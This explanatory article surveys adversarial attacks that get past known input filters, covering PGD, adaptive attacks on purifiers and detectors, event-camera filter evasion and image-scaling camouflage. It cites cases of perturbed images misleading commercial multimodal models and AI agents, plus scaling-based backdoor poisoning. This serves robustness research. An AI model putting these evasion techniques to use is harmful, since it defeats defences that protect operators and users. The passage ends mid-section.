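# Filter-aware adversarial attacks: how attackers get past a known input filter in images, audio and event cameras

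## Input filters as a defence, and what changes when the attacker knows the filter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input can be a photograph, a speech recording, or the stream of brightness changes that an event camera reports. Many defences put a filter in front of the unchanged model. The filter blurs, compresses, resamples or re-synthesises every input, or discards the parts that look suspicious, before the model processes it. These preprocessing defences are easy to add to existing models and can weaken attacks from people who do not know about the filter. In a filter-aware attack, the attacker knows the filter and chooses where in the picture, at what frequencies or at what moments to make the change so that it gets through.

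### Small changes and how to measure them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it to a class of their choice, and in every network they studied they found changes that a viewer could hardly see. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

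*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes chosen by an attacker have more effect than random changes of the same size because their effects add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker can raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then increases the sum, which rises by ε·m·n in total. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the sum rises by about 47. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.12. Real networks are not simple weighted sums, but the paper argues that common designs are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

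"Slightly" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget. Write δ for the change, so that the attacker submits x + δ. Researchers usually cap one of three norms of δ:

- L∞, the largest change to any single value;
- L2, the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change;
- L0, the number of values changed, whatever the size of each change.

A common budget for images is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. An L∞ cap produces a faint texture over the whole picture, while an L0 cap produces a few strong spikes, so a filter that removes spikes may do little to a texture. Norms only approximate what a real attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware, where the attacker can change any amount of the file as long as the program still works.

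### Projected gradient descent

Let f be the model, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for the change δ to the input x that maximises L(f(x+δ), y) within the budget ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Training a network means computing how the loss depends on the weights and changing the weights to lower the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on the input, and changes the input to raise the loss.

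The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the L∞ case as

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y)) ).

Each round moves every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the budget, which for L∞ just means clipping. A pixel that starts at 100 with a budget of 8 has to stay between 92 and 108. With steps of 2 it can reach 108 in four rounds, and further upward steps have no effect, though it can come back down if the gradient changes sign. (A single step of size ε is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.)

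PGD may not find the highest loss, since it can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Their evidence is limited to the networks they tried, and later defences gave PGD more trouble, but it explains why PGD became the default attack.

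PGD also remains effective against commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD at 8/255 on public image encoders to perturb eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards the text "fake news". They then showed the perturbed photographs to commercial models and asked whether the events were real. Grok 4.2 labelled them fake in 97.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. The researchers had access to the internals of the public encoders (a white-box attack), but could only send inputs to the commercial models and read the answers (a black-box attack).

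### The filtered system

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write a filtered classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the filter and g(x) ≈ x. A filter that altered clean inputs much would ruin the classifier's accuracy on them. The hope is that the filter will destroy the perturbation but leave the picture intact. *NADD* (2026) points out that this kind of cleaning does not change how the classifier is trained, whereas adversarial training, the main alternative, requires training the model on attacked inputs.

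*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped the response of several input filters point by point and found that they rarely turn an attacked image back into the clean one. Mostly they smooth and weaken the perturbation, so some of it still reaches the model.

An oblivious attack ignores the filter. The attacker maximises

L(f(x+δ), y)

and then submits the result to a system that computes f(g(x+δ)). An adaptive attack maximises the loss of the system that is really there:

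L(f(g(x+δ)), y).

Including g in the attack changes which patterns PGD favours. In the oblivious version, PGD favours the patterns that change f's output most, including fine-grained ones that g will remove. In the adaptive version, the gradient passes back through g, which shrinks it for patterns that g suppresses, so PGD puts more of the budget into patterns that g lets through. This works directly if g is smooth. Attackers can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for filters without a usable gradient, and expectation over transformation (EOT) for random filters.

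*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests input filters on a system in which a small model answers when it is confident and forwards images it is unsure about to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker tries to overload the cloud by getting every image forwarded. Without an attack, the small model forwarded 46.3% of images, and PGD raised that to 99.9%. Of the twelve filter settings tested, which included JPEG compression, a 3 × 3 median and added noise, the best reduced forwarding to 85.6% against the oblivious attack. When the attack took the filter into account, forwarding was at least 99.8% with every setting. These are forwarding rates rather than misclassification rates, and it is probably easier to make a model unsure than to make it wrong.

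A second experiment, in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), measured accuracy on attacked web pages that an AI agent reads as images. With a JPEG filter, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know the defence and 8.3% when the attack was adaptive. With added Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The adaptive attacker used one perturbation in pixel space and another confined to low frequencies. A page counted as a failure if either of these or the original attack worked, so accuracy could not be higher under the adaptive attack. The estimates are rough because there were only 60 pages, but for each filter the 95% intervals for the two accuracies do not overlap.

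### Purifiers and detectors

A filter can be either a purifier, which passes on a cleaned version of the input, or a detector, which accepts or rejects the input without altering it. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) makes the same distinction for audio and notes that purifying a recording can also remove the traces that show it to be fake.

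To beat a purifier g, the attacker needs f(g(x+δ)) ≠ y, so whatever remains of the change δ after g has to mislead the model f. To beat a detector that works from a summary A(x), the attacker needs f(x+δ) ≠ y while keeping A(x+δ) close to A(x). Here the change doesn't have to survive filtering, because the detector passes accepted inputs to the model unchanged.

Discarding information therefore limits the attacker when the filter is a purifier, but helps the attacker when it is a detector. An attacker can't use fine texture that a purifier removes, but can change fine texture undetected if the detector's summary leaves it out. Suppose the detector checks only the average brightness of an image. The attacker can choose any half of the pixels, raise them by ε and lower the rest by ε without changing the average. More generally, if A consists of k weighted sums of n input values, the input can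 move in at least n − k independent directions without changing A.

The safe way past a detector is to keep A nearly constant, but the attacker only has to stay on the accepting side of the detector's threshold, so detectors that examine the whole input can fail too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a second neural network trained to tell natural digits from attacked ones. It caught 98% of oblivious attacks. They then combined the classifier and detector into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial", and ran an ordinary attack on it, aiming for a wrong digit. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the undefended model.

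### Two filters worked by hand

A three-point moving average replaces each value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. It is linear, so filtering x + δ gives the filtered x plus the filtered δ, and the filter's effect on δ doesn't depend on x.

A three-point average changes the central value of the pattern +ε, −ε, +ε from −ε to (ε − ε + ε)/3 = ε/3. The change at that point is now a third of its original size and has the opposite sign, so it works against the attack. In the pattern +ε, +ε, +ε, the central value stays at 3ε/3 = ε. Patterns that change sign slowly fall between these extremes. In a repeating pattern of four +ε followed by four −ε, the two inner values of each run of four keep their full size and the two outer ones shrink to a third, so two thirds of the change survives on average.

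A three-point median replaces each value with the middle one of the three in its window. In the sequence 10, 10, 50, 10, 10, every window holds at most one 50, so the median is always 10 and the filter removes the spike, as it would a spike of 5,000. In 10, 10, 50, 50, 10, 10, the windows centred on the two 50s each hold two 50s and one 10, so both spikes survive unchanged. Adding the second spike doubles the number of changed values, which an L0 budget limits, but does not increase the largest change, which an L∞ budget limits. In two dimensions, the attacker has to change more values. A spike survives a 3 × 3 median only where it fills at least five of the nine values in the window, so the filter deletes a 2 × 2 block but removes only the corners of a 3 × 3 block.

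These examples show the two basic ways to get past a filter. The attacker can put the change where the filter does not act, as with the constant or slowly varying pattern against the average. The attacker can also spread or shift the change so that it triggers no local test. The second spike does this against the median, because a 50 is no longer an outlier among its neighbours when another 50 is beside it.

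The second move works outside signal processing too. Gu and colleagues also limited each user to a long-run rate of 0.69 forwarded images a second. A user who sends one image a second hits this limit, but ten accounts that each send one every ten seconds produce the same total and stay well below it.

To succeed, an attack must get through the filter and then fool the classifier. A constant shift passes through the moving average unchanged, but in an image it only changes the brightness, which a decent classifier may well ignore. A filter limits the patterns an attacker can use, and only experiments on f can show whether it is vulnerable to any of those that remain.

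### Why designers assume that the attacker knows

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this to adversarial examples and say that it is unreasonable to count on the defence algorithm staying secret, even where the attacker has only black-box access. They allow a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, provided that the attacker knows the distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails, because anyone who knows roughly what the output should be can recover the vector by subtraction.

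Many real attackers may know very little, and a filter that stops them may be worth having. But most filters in use are standard routines, and an attacker unsure which of a dozen is in place can prepare for all of them. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker can test variants privately, through a developer interface or a second account, before using one in public. Athalye and colleagues stress that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. A defence that resists an informed attacker also resists an uninformed one, but the reverse does not hold.

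### What the scores measure

Suppose a filtered model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then perturbs every image, and the model still labels 300 of those 900 correctly, but none of the other 100. Its robust accuracy is 30%. The attack success rate, measured only on the images the model originally labelled correctly, is 600 out of 900, or 67%.

A filter can lower clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the small model's clean accuracy was 73.1% without a filter, and the harshest filter settings lowered it by up to 6.1 points.

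An attack's success rate depends on which images are counted and what the attacker is trying to achieve. With their best filter in place, 85.6% of images were forwarded, but the small model would have forwarded many of these without the attack. Among the images it would have answered itself, the attack succeeded on 77%. The attacker's goal matters even more. In another test, Zhang and colleagues perturbed photographs of celebrities and asked four models who was shown. The models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but they named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%.

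Robust accuracy is measured against particular attacks, and a better attack can only lower it, so Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. If one attack fools the model on the first half of a test set and another fools it on the second half, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% when both are counted. They also recommend raising the perturbation budget until the attack always succeeds. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey, so if a defence still scores above chance at that budget, the test is faulty.

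Designers who run adaptive tests can still run weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and got past every one, though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. They recommend including any preprocessing step in the attack if at all possible. Only a certified defence gives a robustness figure that a better attack within the budget cannot lower, because it comes with a proof covering every such attack on a given input.

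Evaluating a detector requires two figures, the share of attacks it catches and the share of legitimate inputs it rejects, because a stricter threshold raises both. The detectors that did well on digits had to reject 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and those attacks were oblivious, meaning they were made without knowledge of the detector. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, such a detector rejects about 400 legitimate inputs for each attack it receives, and has a 70% chance of catching that attack.

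## The Mask Filter for event cameras, and an attack that moves before it is caught

An event camera, or dynamic vision sensor, records changes in brightness instead of taking pictures at fixed intervals. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, whenever the brightness at that point changes by more than a set amount. An event is written (x, y, p, t), where x and y are the pixel's coordinates, p is the polarity (whether the brightness rose or fell) and t is the time. Pixels where the brightness stays steady send nothing, so when someone waves a hand in front of a still wall, nearly all the events come from the edges of the moving hand.

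Engineers often connect these cameras to a spiking neural network (SNN), whose units also exchange brief signals, or spikes. The most common unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its internal voltage V follows

τ · dV/dt = −V + I(t),

where I(t) is the weighted input from arriving spikes and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. Spikes with positive weights push V up, and between spikes V decays towards zero. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike of its own and V drops back. Several spikes in quick succession can therefore trigger a neuron that the same spikes would not trigger if they came far apart. The network's answer is the class whose output neuron fires most often during the recording.

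An attacker who adds events can change that count. *Security of Event-Based Spiking Neural Networks*, Pira's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, examines one attacked recording of a left-hand wave. The attack made the output neurons for every class fire more, and "hand clap" and "other gestures" overtook the correct class with more than 500 spikes each.

In *DVS-Attacks*, Marchisio, Pira and colleagues (2021) tested whether the noise filters engineers already use with event cameras could stop such attacks. They used two datasets. DVS-Gesture contains 11 kinds of hand and arm gesture, recorded at 128 × 128 pixels, and its test set has 264 recordings. N-MNIST contains 34 × 34 pixel event-camera recordings of the MNIST digits on a screen. Without attacks or filters, their networks correctly classified 92.04% of the gestures and 95% of the digits. The researchers sorted the events into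 short time steps, or frames. Judging by Pira's event counts, a gesture has about 1,500 frames and a digit about 350.

### The two noise filters

Event cameras produce false events mainly because heat and leakage currents make pixels fire at random, and because small differences between transistors leave some "hot" pixels firing almost constantly. *Low Latency Event-Based Filtering and Feature Extraction for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (Linares-Barranco, Perez-Peña and colleagues, 2019) described a filter for each problem, and Marchisio and colleagues adapted both. These filters are purifiers, which delete some events and pass on the rest.

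The Background Activity Filter deletes events that have no recent neighbours. A moving edge sets off adjacent pixels at nearly the same moment, while random noise usually sets off one pixel alone. The filter keeps a table with one cell per pixel. When a pixel fires, the filter writes the time into the cells of all other pixels within a distance s. It then reads the pixel's own cell, which holds the time a neighbour last fired, and deletes the event if that was more than t ago.

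Suppose t is 5 and a pixel fires at time 103. If a neighbour fired at time 100, the gap is 3 and the filter keeps the event. If no neighbour has fired since time 20, the gap is 83 and the filter deletes it.

Marchisio and colleagues' prose and pseudocode give opposite versions of this comparison. In the prose, the filter deletes an event when the gap is shorter than the limit, which would remove the moving hand and keep the noise. In the pseudocode, it deletes an event when the gap is longer. The pseudocode must be right, because it matches the formula of Linares-Barranco and colleagues, Pira's description, and the paper's own remark that a larger limit deletes fewer events.

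The Mask Filter deals with hot pixels by counting the events each pixel produces and deleting all events from any pixel whose count exceeds a threshold T. Marchisio and colleagues call T a "temporal" threshold, but in their pseudocode it is a number of events, not a rate, so a suitable T depends on the length of the recording.

The original filter, by Linares-Barranco and colleagues, counts events for a while, fixes the mask, and then applies it to later events. In Marchisio and colleagues' pseudocode, the filter counts events over the whole recording and then cleans that same recording, so if a pixel exceeds T near the end, its early events are deleted too.

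### Attacks that at least one filter stops

The Sparse Attack is a white-box attack that uses gradients to change events in selected frames, lowering the probability of the correct class. It reduced accuracy to 15.15% on gestures and 4% on digits. The Background Activity Filter restored most of the lost accuracy.

The same group based a defence on this result. *R-SNN* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) reported that, with the Background Activity Filter in place and at the best settings, accuracy was 91.67% on gestures and 94% on digits when the attacker did not know about the filter. Accuracy was exactly the same when the attacker knew about the filter and ran it inside the attack. Pira's thesis presents the other attacks as a follow-up to this work, though the *R-SNN* paper came out about two months after *DVS-Attacks*.

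Identical scores in the oblivious and adaptive tests are a warning sign. The filter compares times and deletes events, so its output changes in jumps and gives an attacker little useful gradient. *R-SNN* does not describe a smooth approximation of the filter, as used in BPDA. Its result shows that one gradient attack failed, which is weak evidence that the filter is secure. The group's other attacks got past the same filter without using gradients.

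- The Frame Attack adds events in both polarities at every pixel on the border of the image, in every frame. It needs no information about the network. Pira puts the cost at roughly 1.5 million extra events per gesture.
- The Corner Attack starts with two pixels in one corner. If the network still answers correctly, the attack tries the other corners and then enlarges the patch.
- The Dash Attack also starts with two adjacent pixels, but it never enlarges the patch. If the first pair fails, it tries another pair elsewhere along the edge.

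The Corner and Dash attacks require only the network's outputs, so they work in a black-box setting. Both continue until the network makes a mistake, which helps explain why they reduced accuracy to zero on both datasets.

All three attacks change adjacent pixels in the same frame. Each false event therefore has a recent neighbour, and the Background Activity Filter removes only events that lack one. This is why Pira chose two pixels rather than one for the Corner Attack. On gestures, the filter's best settings left accuracy at 13.26% against the Frame Attack, 15.15% against the Corner Attack and 28.41% against the Dash Attack. On digits, the best accuracies were 9%, 0% and 1%, in the same order.

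The Mask Filter stops these attacks easily because the same pixels fire throughout the recording. A pixel under the Dash Attack fires in both polarities in about 1,500 frames, producing about 3,000 events, far above the highest threshold in the gesture tests, 225. Deleting these pixels removes little useful information because the hand or digit is usually in the middle of the image and the attacked pixels are at the edge. With the Mask Filter, Pira's accuracy curves under attack were nearly the same as those for clean recordings.

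The table gives accuracy on DVS-Gesture with the best filter setting for each attack. The last row covers an attack designed to get past the Mask Filter.

| Attack | No filter | Best Background Activity Filter | Best Mask Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 15.15% | 91.67% | high when T ≥ 50 |
| Frame | 9.85% | 13.26% | over 90% |
| Corner | 0% | 15.15% | over 90% |
| Dash | 0% | 28.41% | 92.04% |
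| Mask Filter-Aware Dash, th = 50 | 7.95% | 59.09% | 71.21% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the Background Activity Filter works, because its best setting depends on the attack, and a defender has to choose one setting before knowing which attack will come. A limit of t = 10 worked best against the Sparse Attack, while t = 1 worked best against the attack in the last row.

### The Mask Filter-Aware Dash Attack

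The Mask Filter counts events separately for each pixel, so an attacker can stay below the threshold by using many pixels, each for a short time.

The Mask Filter-Aware Dash Attack makes two adjacent pixels fire for th frames, then the next two, and so on along the edge. This looks like a short dash moving along a line, and it moves faster when th is smaller. The attack also uses events of only one polarity, which halves the number of events per pixel.

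For example, in a gesture of 1,500 frames with th = 50, the dash occupies 30 positions in turn and touches about 60 pixels. Each pixel receives at most 50 false events, and the whole attack adds about 3,000.

With T = 100, every attacked pixel is well below the threshold, so the false events reach the network. The filter marks an attacked pixel only if the pixel also produces more than 50 events of its own. If the attack had written both polarities, each pixel would have reached 100 events, and one ordinary event would have pushed it over the threshold.

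With T = 25, each attacked pixel's event count is well above the threshold. The filter then deletes all 50 of the pixel's false events, including the first 25, because it counts events over the whole recording before deleting any.

The experiments follow this pattern. On gestures with th = 50, accuracy stayed below 23.5% when T was larger than th, but recovered to 71.21% when T was 25. With th = 100 or 150, it did not exceed 15% when T was larger than th. On digits, attacks with th = 10, 15 or 20 all reduced accuracy to zero without a filter, and accuracy was no higher than 2% when T was at least th.

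The drawback of a small th is that it slightly weakens the attack. Without a filter, accuracy on gestures rose from 1.89% with th = 150 to 3.78% with th = 100 and 7.95% with th = 50.

The Background Activity Filter did better against the moving dash than against the fixed one. With s = 3 and t = 1, it restored accuracy on gestures to between 54.92% and 59.09%, depending on th. Pira suggests that the moving dash is easier to filter because it spreads over more pixels. This explanation is incomplete because the two active pixels are still adjacent and fire together. On digits, accuracy with the filter never exceeded 30%.

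A filter that learns its mask in advance, like the one Linares-Barranco and colleagues built, has a different weakness. An attacker who waits until the observation period ends can use pixels the mask does not cover. Even the plain Dash Attack should then get through, because the filter has stopped counting.

### What a low threshold costs

If a threshold of 25 defeats the attack, a defender might simply use it all the time. But moving hands also make pixels fire many times, and a low threshold deletes those pixels as well. Pira measured what the Mask Filter does to clean recordings:

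| Threshold T | Clean accuracy, gestures | Clean accuracy, digits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.39% | at most 17% |
| 10 | 41% | 48% |
| 25 | 71.21% | not stated |
| 50 | 87.50% | 95% |
| 200 | 92.04% | not tested |

At T = 25, accuracy on clean gestures is 71.21%, the same as under the attack with th = 50. The filter has apparently removed the attack completely, so the whole loss of 20.83 points comes from the filter itself. Marchisio and colleagues say the attack reduces accuracy by at least 20%, even with the best filter settings. More precisely, the attack forces the defender to choose between a filter that misses it and a filter that itself lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

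Part of the 20-point loss in clean accuracy may come from the spacing of the test values, which jumped from T = 25 to T = 50. By the filter's rule, T = 45 would also have caught pixels that fired about 50 times, and clean accuracy at that setting should lie between 71.21% and 87.50%.

An attacker who knows that T is 25 can also adjust, by setting th to 25 or less instead of 50. The researchers tested no th below 50 on gestures, but the attack weakened only slightly as th fell from 150 to 50, so it would probably still work at a lower th. A designer should assume that the attacker knows T, and so should judge the filter at T = 25 by its accuracy against a matching th, which could be much lower than 71.21%.

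The defender is worse off on digits. The filter's threshold T has to be below 10 to catch an attack with th = 10, but T = 10 already halves accuracy on clean digits. The Mask Filter's best accuracy against this attack was 22%. Marchisio and colleagues report a 65-point loss for digits, which is consistent with the Background Activity Filter's best accuracy of about 30%.

The attack's search was also weaker than it could have been. In the pseudocode, the attacker tests each attempt on the network without the filter and stops once that network makes a mistake. An attacker who tested each attempt on the filtered system could keep moving the dash until that system made a mistake. The accuracies reported with a filter in place are therefore probably too high.

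Other limits make it hard to generalise from the numbers. The gesture network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the digit network had only two layers. The paper lists the full N-MNIST test set of 10,000 digits, but Pira writes that the experiments used 100, so a score of 22% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The attacks also write events directly into the data between the camera and the filter. Neither the paper nor the thesis tests whether someone could produce the same events by moving or flashing something in front of the camera.

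### Using both filters together

*Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* (2022), an overview from the same group, recommends the Background Activity Filter against the Sparse Attack and the Mask Filter against the Frame, Corner and Dash attacks. An obvious next step is to run one filter after the other.

Engineers already use the two filters together to remove ordinary noise. Linares-Barranco and colleagues put both on one chip, and *Noise Filter Modules*, documentation from the camera maker iniVation, describes a single software module with both kinds. Marchisio and colleagues tested the filters only one at a time, and there appears to be no published test of the two in sequence against the Mask Filter-Aware Dash Attack.

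Chaining the two filters should stop the four simpler attacks but probably not the moving dash. False events pass both filters only if each has a recent neighbour and no pixel fires more than T times, and the dash was built to meet both conditions. With T above th, the Mask Filter would delete almost none of the false events, so accuracy on gestures would probably stay near the 59% that the Background Activity Filter achieves alone. With T below th, the Mask Filter would remove the dash, but both filters would degrade the clean recordings.

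The order of the filters could make some difference. If the Background Activity Filter comes first, it removes stray events before the Mask Filter counts events, so fewer useful pixels should exceed T. If the Mask Filter comes first, it leaves gaps in the image, and some real events lose the neighbours they need to pass the Background Activity Filter.

The closest published test is in *Security-Aware Approximate Spiking Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Siddique and Hoque, 2023), which studies networks that save energy by dropping less important connections. Its filter rounds the event data to coarser steps and then deletes events with no recent neighbours. The pseudocode also deletes events at very active positions, although the text mentions only poorly correlated events. On DVS-Gesture, the filter raised accuracy from 12% to 90.01% against the Sparse Attack and from 10% to 91.1% against the Frame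 Attack. Ahmad and colleagues did not test the Dash Attack or its filter-aware version, and they did not adapt the Sparse or Frame Attack to the new filter.

A refractory filter, which limits how soon a pixel can fire again, might do more against the dash than a limit on the pixel's total events. iniVation includes one in the same module. If frames are 1 millisecond long and the filter requires 10 milliseconds between events from one pixel, only about 5 of the 50 false events at each pixel would get through. An attacker could then rotate among ten pairs of pixels, so that each pair fires only once every 10 milliseconds. The filter would also remove events from real gestures. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) tested a similar filter against an attack that changes only the timing of events. Moderate settings hardly weakened the attack but already lowered clean accuracy.

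## Image scaling: changing only the pixels that the scaler reads

Unlike the Mask Filter, which deletes events on purpose, an image scaler discards pixels as a side effect of shrinking a picture. Most image classifiers accept only one input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software first shrinks larger pictures. Several common shrinking methods use only a small share of the pixels. An attacker who changes only those pixels can give the model a different picture from the one people see.

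### How a scaler computes the small image

Take one row of n pixels that has to shrink to n′ pixels, and call β = n/n′ the shrink factor. The scaler moves along the row in steps of β and computes a weighted sum of nearby pixels at each stop:

d(p) = Σᵤ w(g(p) − u) · s(u).

Here s(u) is pixel u of the original row, d(p) is pixel p of the new row, and g(p) is the position of the stop, roughly p·β. The weighting function w is the kernel, and its width σ is the number of pixels it covers.

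If σ is at least β, the windows around neighbouring stops touch or overlap, and every pixel can contribute. If σ is smaller than β, there are gaps between the windows, and pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derive an upper limit on the share r of pixels that count. When the factor and the width are the same in both directions, it is

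r ≤ σ²/β².

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one source pixel for each output pixel, so σ = 1. Shrinking an image from 1024 × 1024 to 256 × 256 gives β = 4, and the scaler reads one pixel in every 4 × 4 block, or 65,536 of 1,048,576 pixels (6.25%). An attacker who sets those pixels controls the whole output, and the other fifteen pixels in each block have no effect on it.

Suppose a block of 16 pixels is a uniform light grey of 200, and the attacker wants the corresponding pixel in the small image to be a dark grey of 40. The attacker lowers the one pixel that the scaler reads by 160, which lowers the block's average by only 10. A person viewing the picture from a normal distance sees something close to the average. The change is twenty times the common L∞ budget of 8/255, but it affects only one pixel in sixteen, so it is small in L0.

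Quiring and colleagues looked up the kernel widths in the source code of three widely used libraries. The percentages in the table are the upper limits that follow from those widths for OpenCV and TensorFlow.

| Method | Width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pixels used at β = 4 | Pixels used at β = 8 | Width in Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6.25% | 2β |
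| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% | 4β |
| Area | β | 100% | 100% | β |

The true share can be lower. At whole-number factors, TensorFlow's sampling points fall exactly on pixels, so the bilinear and bicubic kernels give every neighbouring pixel a weight of zero and both methods behave like nearest-neighbour scaling. The same happens in OpenCV at odd factors. An attacker can set β by choosing the size of the picture.

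### The camouflage attack

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a 2017 paper, had already pointed out that shrinking a 4 × 4 image to 2 × 2 leaves three quarters of the pixels free for camouflage. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, turned the idea into an automatic attack. The attacker starts with a source picture S for people to see and a smaller target picture T for the model to receive, and looks for the smallest change Δ that makes S + Δ shrink to T:

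minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of S + Δ still between 0 and 255. In this formula ε is not a perturbation budget. It is the error the attacker will accept in the small picture, which Xiao and colleagues set at 1% of the brightness range. They also describe a weaker form in which the attacker specifies only T and the large picture can be meaningless.

The problem is easy to solve because these scalers are linear. Shrinking an image A means multiplying it by two matrices, scale(A) = L·A·R, whose entries depend only on the scaling method and the image's sizes before and after scaling. Standard quadratic programming can then find Δ one column or row at a time.

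The optimization problem doesn't involve the classifier, so an attack image works on any model behind the same scaler. Even a model that resists ordinary adversarial examples is fooled, because the scaled image it receives is a genuine picture of a different subject from the full-size one. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applies the same method to training data, where someone checking the full-size pictures would see nothing wrong.

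Xiao and colleagues inferred the scalers of four commercial image-recognition services from test queries. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other subjects and sent the photographs to all four services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every picture a sheep or goat. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The first three companies confirmed the problem and began working on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

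These tests established that the small picture came out as planned. Quiring and colleagues also tested whether 36 participants would notice the changes in the large one. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed the hidden picture in most attack images once the shrink factor exceeded 5. For Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always spotted it. Pillow widens these kernels as the shrink factor grows, so the attacker has to alter pixels everywhere. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also recommends this widening, usually called antialiasing, as a remedy.

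### Using every pixel, or repairing the few that count

The analysis by Quiring and colleagues led to two kinds of defence. The first is to use a scaler in which every pixel affects the output, such as area scaling, which averages each block. To lower the grey block's average from 200 to 40, an attacker now has to remove 2,560 units of brightness in total. This requires changing at least thirteen of the sixteen pixels, because setting twelve to black doesn't remove enough.

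Quiring and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks on area scaling. One spread small changes over each block, and the other changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the intended small picture but largely overwrote the source. The second typically changed about half the pixels, although 28% was enough for a few images.

The researchers also used the peak signal-to-noise ratio to measure how closely each attack image matched its source. They treated values above 25 decibels as a strong match and values below 15 as a failed attack. The two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7. When the attacker could pick the most suitable source for each target, the averages rose to 16 and 12. Since 16 is just above the failure threshold, the verdict in that case depends on the researchers' own inspection, and they could see the target every time.

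Area scaling can blur detail that the classifier needs. The manipulated pixels also still enter the average, so the classifier does not always recover the right label.

The second defence keeps the vulnerable scaler but first repairs the pixels it will use. For each of these pixels, the filter takes a surrounding window of 2β × 2β pixels, ignores any others in it that the scaler uses, and replaces the central pixel with either the median of the remaining pixels or one of them chosen at random. No attack made without knowledge of these filters succeeded. The median filter restored the source picture's label in at least 99.6% of cases, and the random filter in 88% to 98%.

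An attacker who knows about the median filter can change the rest of the window until its median matches the planted pixel. This attack began to work only when the attacker could rewrite about 40% of each window, but rewriting even 20% left clear traces. In a second user study, participants noticed the manipulation in the vast majority of cases. Quiring and colleagues concluded that their defence "prevents all possible attack variants".

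Their appendix adds the qualification that a median is harder to move the further it has to go. Take a window with the nine values 96 to 104, whose median is 100. To raise the median to 200, the attacker has to change five pixels by about 100 each. To raise it to 102, they only have to change the 100 and the 101 to 102. Replacing a cat with a dog requires large shifts in the median, while an ordinary adversarial perturbation requires small ones.

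### Attacking the scaler and the classifier together

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, exploited this difference by hiding an adversarial perturbation for the classifier, rather than a second picture, in the pixels that the scaler uses. They optimised the perturbation against the whole system at once.

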